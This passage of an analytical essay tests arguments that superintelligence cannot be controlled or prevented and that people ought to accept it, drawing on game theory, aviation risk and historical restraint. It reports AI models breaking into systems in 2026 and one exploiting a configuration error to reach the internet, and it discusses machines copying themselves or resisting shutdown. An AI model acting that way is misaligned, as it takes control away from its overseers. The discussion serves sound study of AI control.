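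The proof has the same form as the one about halting, and its conclusion can be avoided in the same way. Suppose a system may install a new version of itself only after a fixed checker has verified a proof that the new version obeys a certain rule. The system could keep changing indefinitely, and every version would obey the rule. The checker would reject some harmless improvements, and progress might be slow. Gumbau Mezquita says arrangements like this sacrifice generality, because they limit what the system can become. That is true, but people could do without an AI that has no such limits.

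He also argues that supervision by another AI only moves the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and would need its own supervisor. This is a good objection to a supervisor that has to work everything out. It is weaker if the AI must supply the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one and a small, fixed program can do it. People would still have to trust that program and the computer it runs on.

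Nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do, and this is the larger obstacle even for the verified superintelligence that Aguirre concedes might be possible in theory.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy uses other arguments besides the halting problem. In *On Controllability of AI*, he asks how people can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and distinguishes four kinds of control. He illustrates them with a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

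| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could do with some exercise |

His argument against explicit control relies on a paradox. If an AI is ordered to "Disobey!", it fails to follow the order whether it obeys or disobeys, so no AI can follow every order. This is correct, but it is equally true of soldiers, dogs and anything else that takes orders. An AI could reply that the order makes no sense, wait for the next one, and still be under all the control people need, as long as it followed the orders that matter, such as an order to shut down.

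Under delegated control the AI makes the decisions, so people have no control by definition. Yampolskiy argues that they wouldn't be safe either. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people might be so different from present ones that serving them would mean replacing everyone alive, and that they might even decide humanity should die out. This is a fair warning about the proposal. But he also claims that any superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values wouldn't be very useful. That doesn't follow, because an adviser can share our values and be useful for what it knows, as a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants and still help by knowing more medicine.

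Yampolskiy gives implicit and aligned control much less attention. He treats them as points between the two extremes, where people trade some safety for control, or the reverse, with no guarantee of either. But the size of the trade matters. A passenger whose car pulls over at the first safe place gives up a few seconds of control and is much safer for it. Yampolskiy allows that developers could find a balance at which a system would "be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

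He also argues that no person could predict everything a superintelligence would decide, because that person would then be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. But people can limit behaviour they can't predict. For example, nobody can reliably predict a strong chess program's next move, yet people can be sure it will be legal because the software that runs the game rejects illegal moves.

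Stuart Russell has an answer to all proofs about arbitrary programs, which Yampolskiy quotes. People won't have to control a machine that arrives from outer space, because they will design it themselves and can choose a design that they know how to control. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but expects it to go otherwise in practice. A leading AI conference might attract 10,000 people, and its safety workshop 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, their chance of building the first general AI is

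$$\frac{100\times 10}{100\times 10+9{,}900}\approx 9\%$$

That leaves about a 91% chance that the first one will be, in effect, an arbitrary program. The calculation is very rough, and a system that a company has trained and tested for years is hardly a random choice from all possible programs, whoever built it. More importantly, the figure depends on how many people attend a workshop, so it would change if more of them went. This part of the case for uncontrollability is a forecast about priorities rather than a theorem.

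### No guarantee and no control

Yampolskiy sets out to show that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He concludes that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones, and that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. This conclusion is far stronger than his original claim and doesn't follow from it. He also argues that the burden of proof falls on those who think control is possible, and that nobody has met it. The lack of a proof that control is possible may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

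In a paper on containment, Haider defines "complete control" as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable for superintelligence. Few things that people call controlled would meet this standard.

Airliners don't. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which they take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. An aircraft that flies for 60,000 hours then has the following chance of suffering a given failure of this kind:

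$$60{,}000\times 10^{-9}=0.00006$$

or about one in 17,000. In a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft, the chance that at least one will suffer it is about 45%. So the regulators openly accept that the failure may well happen to somebody. Nobody concludes that pilots can't control aircraft.

Yampolskiy answers that the stakes are different. "With respect to potential existential impacts, there is no such thing as partial safety," he writes. When an airliner crashes, investigators find out why and other aircraft become safer, but nobody would be left to investigate human extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone also means eight million expected deaths, and no regulator would license an aircraft with an expected toll that high.

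He adds that every security system eventually fails if you wait long enough. This is true if the risk stays the same. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

and it goes on falling towards zero. At 0.01% a year it would be about 99% for the century. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all future time would be less than 2%, even though no single year was ever perfectly safe. A risk that never quite disappears therefore doesn't have to end in disaster, provided that it shrinks quickly enough. Whether it would shrink is another matter. Safety methods might improve each year, but so might the machine they have to restrain.

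High stakes are a very good reason to insist that the risk be tiny, but they don't make the risk larger or show that a machine with a 99.9% chance of staying under control is uncontrollable. Taken literally, "no such thing as partial safety" would also mean that a 50% chance of extinction was no worse than a 1% chance. Yampolskiy doesn't believe this, since he ends by urging researchers to make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which he calls "a lot better than doing nothing".

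Superintelligence, unlike aviation, has no credible estimate of its risk. Aviation's figure of one in a billion is credible because engineers can test parts until they break and have studied decades of accidents. Nobody has comparable evidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and an estimate of its risk could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A regulator who applied the aviation standard would refuse to certify a superintelligence until its builders could state the risk and defend the figure.

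## Whether its creation can be prevented

A regulator who refuses to certify a superintelligence protects people only if nobody builds one without a certificate. Step 4 of the escape-velocity argument, the inevitability claim, is that somebody will. No theorem bears on this, so the evidence comes from how governments, companies and scientists have handled other tempting technologies and what they did about AI in 2026.

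### Why prevention looks hopeless

The usual starting point is Sutton's first step, that no authority speaks for all of humanity. If one country bans superintelligence, researchers elsewhere can carry on. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, restates Vinge's worry that holding back alone only lets someone else, perhaps less careful, build it first. A worldwide ban would avoid this but would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce, because AI changes quickly and the same systems have civilian and military uses.

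The rewards are also very large and arrive early. AI companies sell each model while they work on the next, whereas a half-built atomic bomb is worth little to its owner. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest stock-market listing in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Knowledge of how to train models also spreads, because specialists take it with them when they move from one leading company to another. They keep that knowledge even if a government closes their laboratory.

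Cheaper computing may be the most serious difficulty, because it gets worse with time. Suppose, for illustration, that the first superintelligence would cost $100 billion to train, and that better chips and methods halve the cost every year. After ten years it would cost about $100 million, and after twenty less than $100,000. Inspectors would at first have to watch a few enormous data centres, and eventually offices and garages. A ban that covered research on chips and methods would slow the halving, but it would have to restrict much more than superintelligence.

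### Inevitable by what date

The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is hard to test unless it includes a date, as the blogger Fernando Borretti argues in *On Inevitability* (2026). Almost anything will happen if you wait long enough, so people can slide from the plausible view that humans won't be the dominant intelligence in a million years to the conclusion that companies may as well build a superintelligence now. Borretti compares this to arguing, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" He suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. People could refute the claim that superintelligence is 10-inevitable by going ten years without building it.

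In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace suspects that people who worry about AI make a similar mistake. She thinks they may treat any pressure as unlimited, and so see no value in a delay unless AI can be held back forever. A twenty-year delay would be worth a lot to people alive now, even if somebody built the machine the year after it ended.

Borretti thinks the creation of a superintelligence is not inevitable in the near future, because so few people could build one. Advancing the frontier takes hundreds of billions of dollars and a small circle of experts, and he counts only two frontier companies, both in the same city. The spread of nuclear weapons once looked more certain than superintelligence does now, since Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted them and even North Korea eventually built one.

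Probably more than two companies matter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he's right, closing the two leaders would gain the world about a year at most, unless their rivals slowed down too. Some might, because they learn partly by copying the leaders. Chipmaking is more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print nearly all of the most advanced chips, and a rival would need many years to catch up.

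Borretti also answers the argument from profit. Like Aguirre, he doubts that the winners would keep their gains, and he adds that governments often restrict profitable activities. His example is nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere". That is an exaggeration, since reactors produce about 9% of the world's electricity and China is building many more. But he is right that regulation has made them slow and expensive to build in several rich countries.

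Borretti disputes the belief that historical trends lead inevitably to superintelligence, arguing that the same trends could equally lead to humans who upgrade themselves or upload their minds. Since these futures exclude one another, the trends can't make all of them inevitable.

### Technologies that people left alone

If people had built everything that was possible and profitable, history would support the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, but Grace argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most possible machines would be useless, so nobody builds them. She thinks a superintelligence likely to destroy its owner would be useless too, however clever it is. People might still build one by mistake, but they would have no deep economic incentive to.

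Even valuable technologies can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that caution can hold back a technology for decades and do great harm.

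Maas collected dozens of cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology. Three well-known examples differ greatly in how long the restraint lasted and why.

Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. Rival lords had used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth century while fighting to rule the country. The Tokugawa family won, and from the early 1600s its government brought gunsmiths under its control and limited what they could make. A few workshops went on making guns under licence, so the policy was not a complete ban, though it is usually called one. It lasted because one government ruled the whole country, had an interest in keeping its subjects weak, and faced no serious foreign threat. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan soon began to buy and make modern weapons.

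Sweden began secret research on nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the 1960s its engineers knew much of what they needed to build a bomb. The government gave up the effort and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, many voters and members of the governing party opposed it, and officials expected some American protection in a war with the Soviet Union. Sweden's restraint has lasted almost sixty years, and it isn't unusual. According to Maas, countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

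Biologists paused much earlier in their research, and for a much shorter time. In 1974, soon after learning to combine DNA from different species, leading researchers asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments that might create dangerous organisms. Less than a year later, in February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier work. The voluntary halt held because few laboratories could do the experiments, the scientists knew one another, and many depended on the same public funders. They later relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

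These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever gives them an advantage. Other items on Maas's list are weaker evidence. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them, so the delay was hardly a decision about risk. The generals who declined to build a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima may have had no use for it.

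Maas recognises that motives are hard to establish, but he thinks people underestimate restraint overall. The weapons that countries built are better remembered than the plans they abandoned, and people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than people at the time often expected.

### Why AI is a harder case

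Maas doesn't think this record provides a reliable plan for AI. Countries and companies have found it easier to give up a technology that needed many years of work before it earned money, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI already earns money and belongs to many companies. Public dislike is the only one of these conditions that may be growing, judging from the wide support for the Statement on Superintelligence.

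Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many people still count non-proliferation as a success, because each of the nine controls its own weapons and has reasons not to use them. If nobody could control a superintelligence, prevention would have to work without a single exception.

Human gene editing shows how hard it is to prevent the first violation of a rule. Scientists in many countries agreed that nobody should use the technique to make babies, but in 2018 one researcher in China did it anyway. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and few people have openly tried to follow him. The rule survived because the violation affected only three children, but after one violation of a rule against superintelligence, it might be too late to enforce the rule again.

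However, a superintelligence would probably be much harder to build secretly than an edited embryo. With present methods, it would take a large data centre that uses as much electricity as a city and is visible in satellite images. Secrecy would become easier if computing became cheap enough. So the strongest historical case for prevention applies to the next several years, when inspectors could still look for large data centres. People could use those years to develop better inspection methods.

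### Who gains from the claim

Many of the people who most often say that superintelligence is coming also sell AI. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the two are connected. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that executives present a choice as inevitable, and that when they say nobody can stop progress they mean "you can't stop us". The claim helps them raise money and resist regulation. It also lets them present themselves as the responsible guardians of a dangerous technology that somebody worse would otherwise build.

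He finds the usual forecast suspiciously convenient. For decades people have predicted human-level AI in five to 20 years, which is soon enough to justify investment now and far enough away that nobody will be held accountable for the forecast. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) likewise advises readers to notice who says AI is inevitable and why.

This is a good reason to check the claim carefully, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Surgeons earn money from operations they recommend, but some patients do need surgery. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he still regards more powerful AI as inevitable. Failed forecasts are also weak evidence about present ones, because AI systems in 2026 can do many things that those of 1970 or 2000 couldn't.

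In 2012 L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture, began to call the attitude the "Borg complex", after the aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. He applied the term to writers who state or assume that "resistance to technology is futile". In The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, he lists the symptoms, which include making grand claims without support, calling critics Luddites and predicting a bleak future for anyone who refuses to adapt.

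Sacasas also finds it odd that people who have the complex spend money and use their influence to make sure everyone adopts AI, since they could relax if they really thought it would happen anyway. He calls this "manufactured inevitability". His examples include Ohio State University, which has made the use of AI part of its students' education, and software updates that add AI features nobody asked for. The spending also has an innocent explanation, since a company can be sure that people will adopt AI and still want them to adopt its own product first.

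Most of Eisikovits's examples concern the use of AI, which people can reverse. He points out that smartphones came to seem an unchangeable fact of life, but American schools began to ban them when evidence appeared that they were harming teenagers. But the schools had years to observe the harm and change their minds, and people might not have that time with a superintelligence.

The greatest harm of believing in inevitability may be that it weakens people's sense of responsibility. Sacasas quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in the 1970s that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in 2026, described a less comfortable version of this belief. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel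 their companies are "trapped in a race": if the companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

### A forecast that can make itself true

The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is a forecast about people who may hear it and act on it, unlike the forecast of an eclipse, which has no effect on whether the eclipse happens. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

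O'Sullivan describes how this happens. Investors fund AI companies because superintelligence seems near, researchers join them because that's where the funding is, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research then have fewer people and less money, and the forecast comes closer to being true.

It can also happen because of what rivals expect of each other. Suppose two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligence or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show what the first developer gets.

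| | The other restrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| The first restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The first builds | 3 | 1 |

The game is the same for the second developer. Both do best if both hold back, but a developer who holds back alone gets nothing. Let $q$ be the probability that a developer puts on the other's restraint. Holding back is worth $4q$ on average, and building is worth $3q+(1-q)$, so restraint pays only if

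$$4q \geq 3q+(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose each developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and building 2.2, so both hold back and each gets 4. Then both read several articles confidently claiming that nobody can stop superintelligence, and they lower their estimates to 40%. Holding back now has an expected payoff of 1.6 and building 1.8, so both build and each gets 1. The technology and the rewards haven't changed, so the articles' prediction comes true only because the developers believed it.

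This works only because mutual restraint is better for each developer than winning alone. If a lone builder got 5 instead of 3, building would be better whatever the other developer did, and trust would make no difference. A developer who expects to control a superintelligence and profit from it may well see the game that way, but one who agrees with Aguirre would not. So developers have to be persuaded both that winning would be bad for them and that their rivals will hold back.

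Grace reaches a similar result with a game in which building might destroy everyone. Each of two players has ten units and loses one by building. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. If they survive, a lone builder takes the other's ten units. Each player then does best by copying the other.

The chance of destruction determines what kind of game it is. With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance is below 45% and never build if it's above 90%. Between the two, the best choice depends on what the other player does. At 50%, a player should hold back only if they are at least 80% sure the other will too. Grace stresses that her numbers are made up and that extinction would be a far greater loss than ten units. If destruction were a loss of 100 units, the lower limit would fall from 45% to about 8%. She reports that the median AI researcher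 in a survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. That range includes 8%, so whether such a researcher should race could depend on a modest change in the payoffs.

Grace also considers a more complicated race, in which developers divide their effort between speed and safety. In one version, the rival puts everything into speed, and a developer who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. Safety is still the developer's best choice, because the rival can use half of the safety work, and losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning with an unsafe machine. Grace uses this example to show that the advice to race can be wrong even when the rival is racing, but she doesn't claim that the real world is like this.

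Trust gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a developer has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could undo the others' restraint by building a superintelligence. To be 50% sure that all five will hold back, the developer has to be about 87% sure of each, because $0.87^5$ is about 0.5. Inspection helps because it lets the developer see that a rival's data centres are idle instead of guessing.

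Talks between governments help too. People often say the United States can't slow down because China wouldn't. Grace replies that if only that fear is stopping America, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Borretti thinks the two governments could cooperate because neither wants to destroy its own country. But both would have to see the danger, as Aguirre said, and each would have to believe that the other saw it.

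### Slowing down in 2026

After its models' break-ins in July 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI overhauled its security before resuming, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

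Between the two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for the whole industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that the July incident would have been much worse with more capable agents. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

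Amodei's plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its rivals. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right.

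In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained its next model, and that no incident had caused the delay. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move.

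The American government was less willing to slow down. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and has no legal force. The accord has had some effect, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited it when giving four outside organisations, including METR, access to its unreleased models and records. States can also act when the president won't. The same article reports that California had sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

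The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline gives them a way to exchange the kind of information they would need for an agreement, though it doesn't limit what either country builds.

These events count against the strongest form of the inevitability claim, that competition is too fierce for anyone to stop even briefly. Two leading companies stopped some of their most important work for weeks while their rivals carried on, and one of them also gave up a planned product.

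How much they gave up is less clear. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article from December 2026, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the training run's original date or will see it start. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though a stock index was adding the company that day, which would have raised the price anyway. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continued during the delay.

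In the two-developer game, a pause changes a rival's decision only if the rival believes the pause is real. An announcement that nobody can check does little to convince the rival, so the outside evaluators matter more than the six weeks. Mixed signals don't help either. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to stay in front so that they will copy its safety practices. He notes that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, but thinks it works less well.

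### From weeks to years

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it's possible to build AI safely. Only the first has much to do with whether stopping is feasible, since the other two are reasons not to want it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, so he thinks at least one company could stop if its leaders changed their minds.

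The year or two he hopes to gain is much longer than any delay companies managed in 2026. Even one year would equal nearly nine delays of six weeks. He thinks American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only the Americans slowed down, Chinese companies could catch up before the slowdown ended. He therefore also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop its companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might slow China down, but they could also make it harder to persuade the Chinese government that an American slowdown was more than a way to stay ahead.

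Amodei now wants legislation, because voluntary rules don't bind companies that refuse to join. One of his proposals is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and he wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. That would allow at most about four to six generations of models a year, with no limit on the gains in each. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. To enforce such a limit, somebody would have to measure the gap reliably, and a flexible limit might rise whenever companies came close to it.

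A halt lasting years would face pressures that barely affect a six-week delay. Companies would lose revenue, researchers would leave for countries without a ban, computing would get cheaper, and governments that hadn't agreed to the halt would come to power. Sweden kept to its decision through many changes of government, but it wasn't giving up a source of income. The events of 2026 don't show whether the major powers could keep such an agreement, because they haven't tried to make one.

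The pauses are also weak evidence about whether people could halt a system far more capable than they are. OpenAI's managers could stop a training run because the model depended on computers that the company ran, and the model Anthropic delayed didn't exist yet. A company could not rely on the same control to stop a superintelligence that had copied itself to other computers or persuaded people to protect it. Once a superintelligence was running, people would have to restrain the machine itself, whereas preventing it from being built requires them to restrain other people, which they have sometimes done for decades.

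## Whether acceptance follows from futility

Suppose nobody prevents a superintelligence and people lose control of it. According to step 5 of the escape-velocity argument, resistance is therefore futile and people should accept what comes. Ancient philosophers knew an argument of almost the same form about whether a sick person should call a doctor.

### The idle argument

The Roman writer Cicero gives the argument in *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English. When you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the "idle argument" because anyone who followed it would never do anything. Cicero points out that the same conclusion seems to follow without the word "fate" if the statement "You will recover" has always been either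 true or false.

*'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) generalises the premise to any event and any related action: if the event will occur, it will occur whether or not you act. This could mean only that the event will occur along with whatever you actually do, which is true but leaves open whether your action helped bring it about. Or it could mean that the event would still occur if you acted differently, which is often false. For example, a driver who will get home safely tonight wouldn't do so with her eyes shut. The premise sounds undeniable because people interpret it the first way, but the conclusion follows only if it is interpreted the second way.

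The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he denied that this makes action pointless. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he can't be fated to do so "whether or not he has an opponent", because nobody can wrestle alone. In the same way, Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Recovery from an illness may also be complex, in which case calling the doctor is as fated as getting well. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) gives a modern version of this reply, that precautions may save you, and if they do, you were fated to take them.

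Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought this line of argument careless. He argued that if fate governed everything, nothing would be in our power, but some things are in our power, so fate doesn't govern everything. *On Fate* therefore contains two reasons not to be idle, one for people who believe in fate and one for people who don't. The Stoics' reply may not fully succeed. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the idle argument as a good objection to them, while agreeing that many of Alexander's other arguments rest on a misunderstanding. But that dispute is about whether everything is fated, and the escape-velocity argument concerns only one event.

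"Somebody will build a superintelligence" is a complex fact because it depends on other people's actions, just as Milo's wrestling match depends on an opponent. Engineers have to design the machine, investors have to pay for it and governments have to let them. A forecaster may be confident that they will all do so, but the engineers, investors and governments can't use the forecast as their reason, because it is only a prediction of what they will choose. An engineer who works on the machine because "it's coming anyway" overlooks that its arrival depends partly on what engineers choose to do.

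Chrysippus's reply doesn't show that effort will succeed. Some illnesses kill the patient whatever the doctor does, and if step 3 is right, people who have lost control of a superintelligence are in that position. But a doctor can still relieve the pain of a patient he can't cure, and Socrates could choose what to do before his death even though he couldn't change its date. Likewise, people who were certain to lose control might still affect when it happened, what sort of machine took over, and how well they lived afterwards.

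### When a small chance is worth taking

Someone who calls resistance futile may mean only that it is very unlikely to work. In that case, resisting is still worthwhile if

$$pS>C$$

where $p$ is the amount by which resistance raises the chance of keeping control, $S$ is the value of what people would save, and $C$ is the cost of resisting. Only the increase counts. If people had a 1% chance of keeping control without doing anything, that 1% is no reason to act.

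Suppose that losing control would kill all eight billion people alive, and that a programme of inspections costing $1 trillion would reduce the chance of this by one percentage point. The programme would then save an expected 80 million lives:

$$0.01\times 8\text{ billion}=80\text{ million}$$

The programme would cost $12,500 for each life at stake. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that standard, the programme would be worth its price even if it reduced the chance of those deaths by only about one in 1,000.

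The calculation is less lopsided if people would survive the loss of control. Suppose they valued keeping control at only 1% of what they valued their lives. To be worthwhile, the programme would then have to reduce the chance of losing control by about 0.1 percentage points. So the case for giving up depends on showing that the reduction would be far smaller than one percentage point. That is hard to show because it requires a forecast about governments, which have sometimes restrained dangerous technologies for decades.

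The rule gives absurd results if people can make up the chance $p$. Anyone can describe a scheme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing some enormous loss, and nobody could fund all such schemes. The estimate of $p$ needs some evidence, and the money should go to resistance only if it wouldn't do more good elsewhere. A one-in-100 chance isn't that small, since people buy fire insurance against smaller ones.

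The trillion dollars also leaves out what may be the largest loss, the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that delaying it is the only way to gain the 1% chance of survival. Each year of delay would then mean six million certain deaths, while the delay as a whole would save an expected 80 million lives. On these numbers, a delay would be worthwhile only if it lasted no more than about 13 years. Someone with a fatal disease could reasonably want a much shorter delay than a healthy twenty-year-old would. Delay would also lead to fewer deaths if narrow systems could provide many of the same medicines, as Aguirre hopes.

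### The case for yielding

The rule also assumes that failed resistance leaves people no worse off than if they hadn't tried. This is doubtful if they are resisting a superintelligence that already exists. It might have been willing to treat people well, but after they tried to shut it down, it would have good reason to disarm them, watch them closely or confine them, even if it wasn't vengeful. People would have ruined their relations with it for a very small chance of stopping it.

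Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Let keeping control be worth 100 to people, living under a superintelligence that treats them well 60, and living under a hostile one nothing. People who yield to a well-disposed machine get 60. Suppose that resistance has a 1% chance of success, and that if it fails, there is a probability $h$ that it makes the machine hostile. Resistance is then worth

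$$0.01\times 100+0.99\times(1-h)\times 60$$

This exceeds 60 only if $h$ is below about 0.7%, so even a 1% chance of provoking the machine would make yielding the better choice.

The result depends heavily on valuing life under the superintelligence at 60. If people valued it at only 1, resistance would be worthwhile even if a failed attempt would almost certainly provoke the superintelligence, because they would have almost nothing to lose. So the argument for yielding works for people who already trust the superintelligence to treat them fairly well. It gets weaker the worse they expect their treatment to be, and most people who want to resist expect to be treated very badly.

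History also gives some limited support to yielding. The Mongol armies of the thirteenth century often spared cities that surrendered and destroyed cities that fought. Leniency served their interests, because it encouraged other cities to surrender and left people they could tax and recruit. A superintelligence that had defeated the only opponent able to threaten it would have no one left to persuade to surrender. Eventually it might have no use for human labour either, so people who yielded would be relying on its goodwill.

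None of this applies to stopping people from building a superintelligence, because a later machine with no grudge against people would have little reason to punish them for a failed treaty. The argument is a reason to treat existing AI systems decently, especially if they might be conscious. People can keep their promises to an AI and avoid needless cruelty while keeping the ability to switch it off. Sutton, who compares control of powerful AIs to slavery, would probably say that keeping this ability is itself hostile. If it is, good relations would require people to give up control before they knew whether the machine deserved their trust.

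### Giving up, making peace and approving

A woman with terminal cancer may decide to stop treatment because it makes her miserable and no longer helps. She may also come to terms with dying. Neither means she thinks it is good that she is dying.

People can do any of these things without the others. The citizens of a conquered country may put down their weapons without ever being reconciled to defeat. A soldier may be at peace with dying and still go on fighting. Faggella approves of succession by a worthy successor, but he would want people to refuse an unworthy one.

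"Accept" can mean to stop resisting, to make peace with an outcome or to approve of it, so an argument for giving up can seem to prove more than it does. If resistance were futile, that would be a good reason to stop. It might also be a reason to make peace, since anger and dread would spoil the time people had left. But it would not be a reason to approve, just as the fact that nobody can prevent the Sun from eventually making the Earth uninhabitable doesn't make that outcome good.

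In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for why people move so readily from expecting succession to welcoming it. He starts with the people who build AI, most of whom know the argument that it could end in disaster. They are making it more capable, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Other people are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, afraid of extinction, or anxious not to be on the losing side of history. A belief that AI ought to replace humanity would relieve all of these feelings, and Kulveit expects such beliefs to spread whether or not they are true. He suggests that anyone drawn to an elegant solution in which they are the hero should pause, and perhaps learn to live with the tension.

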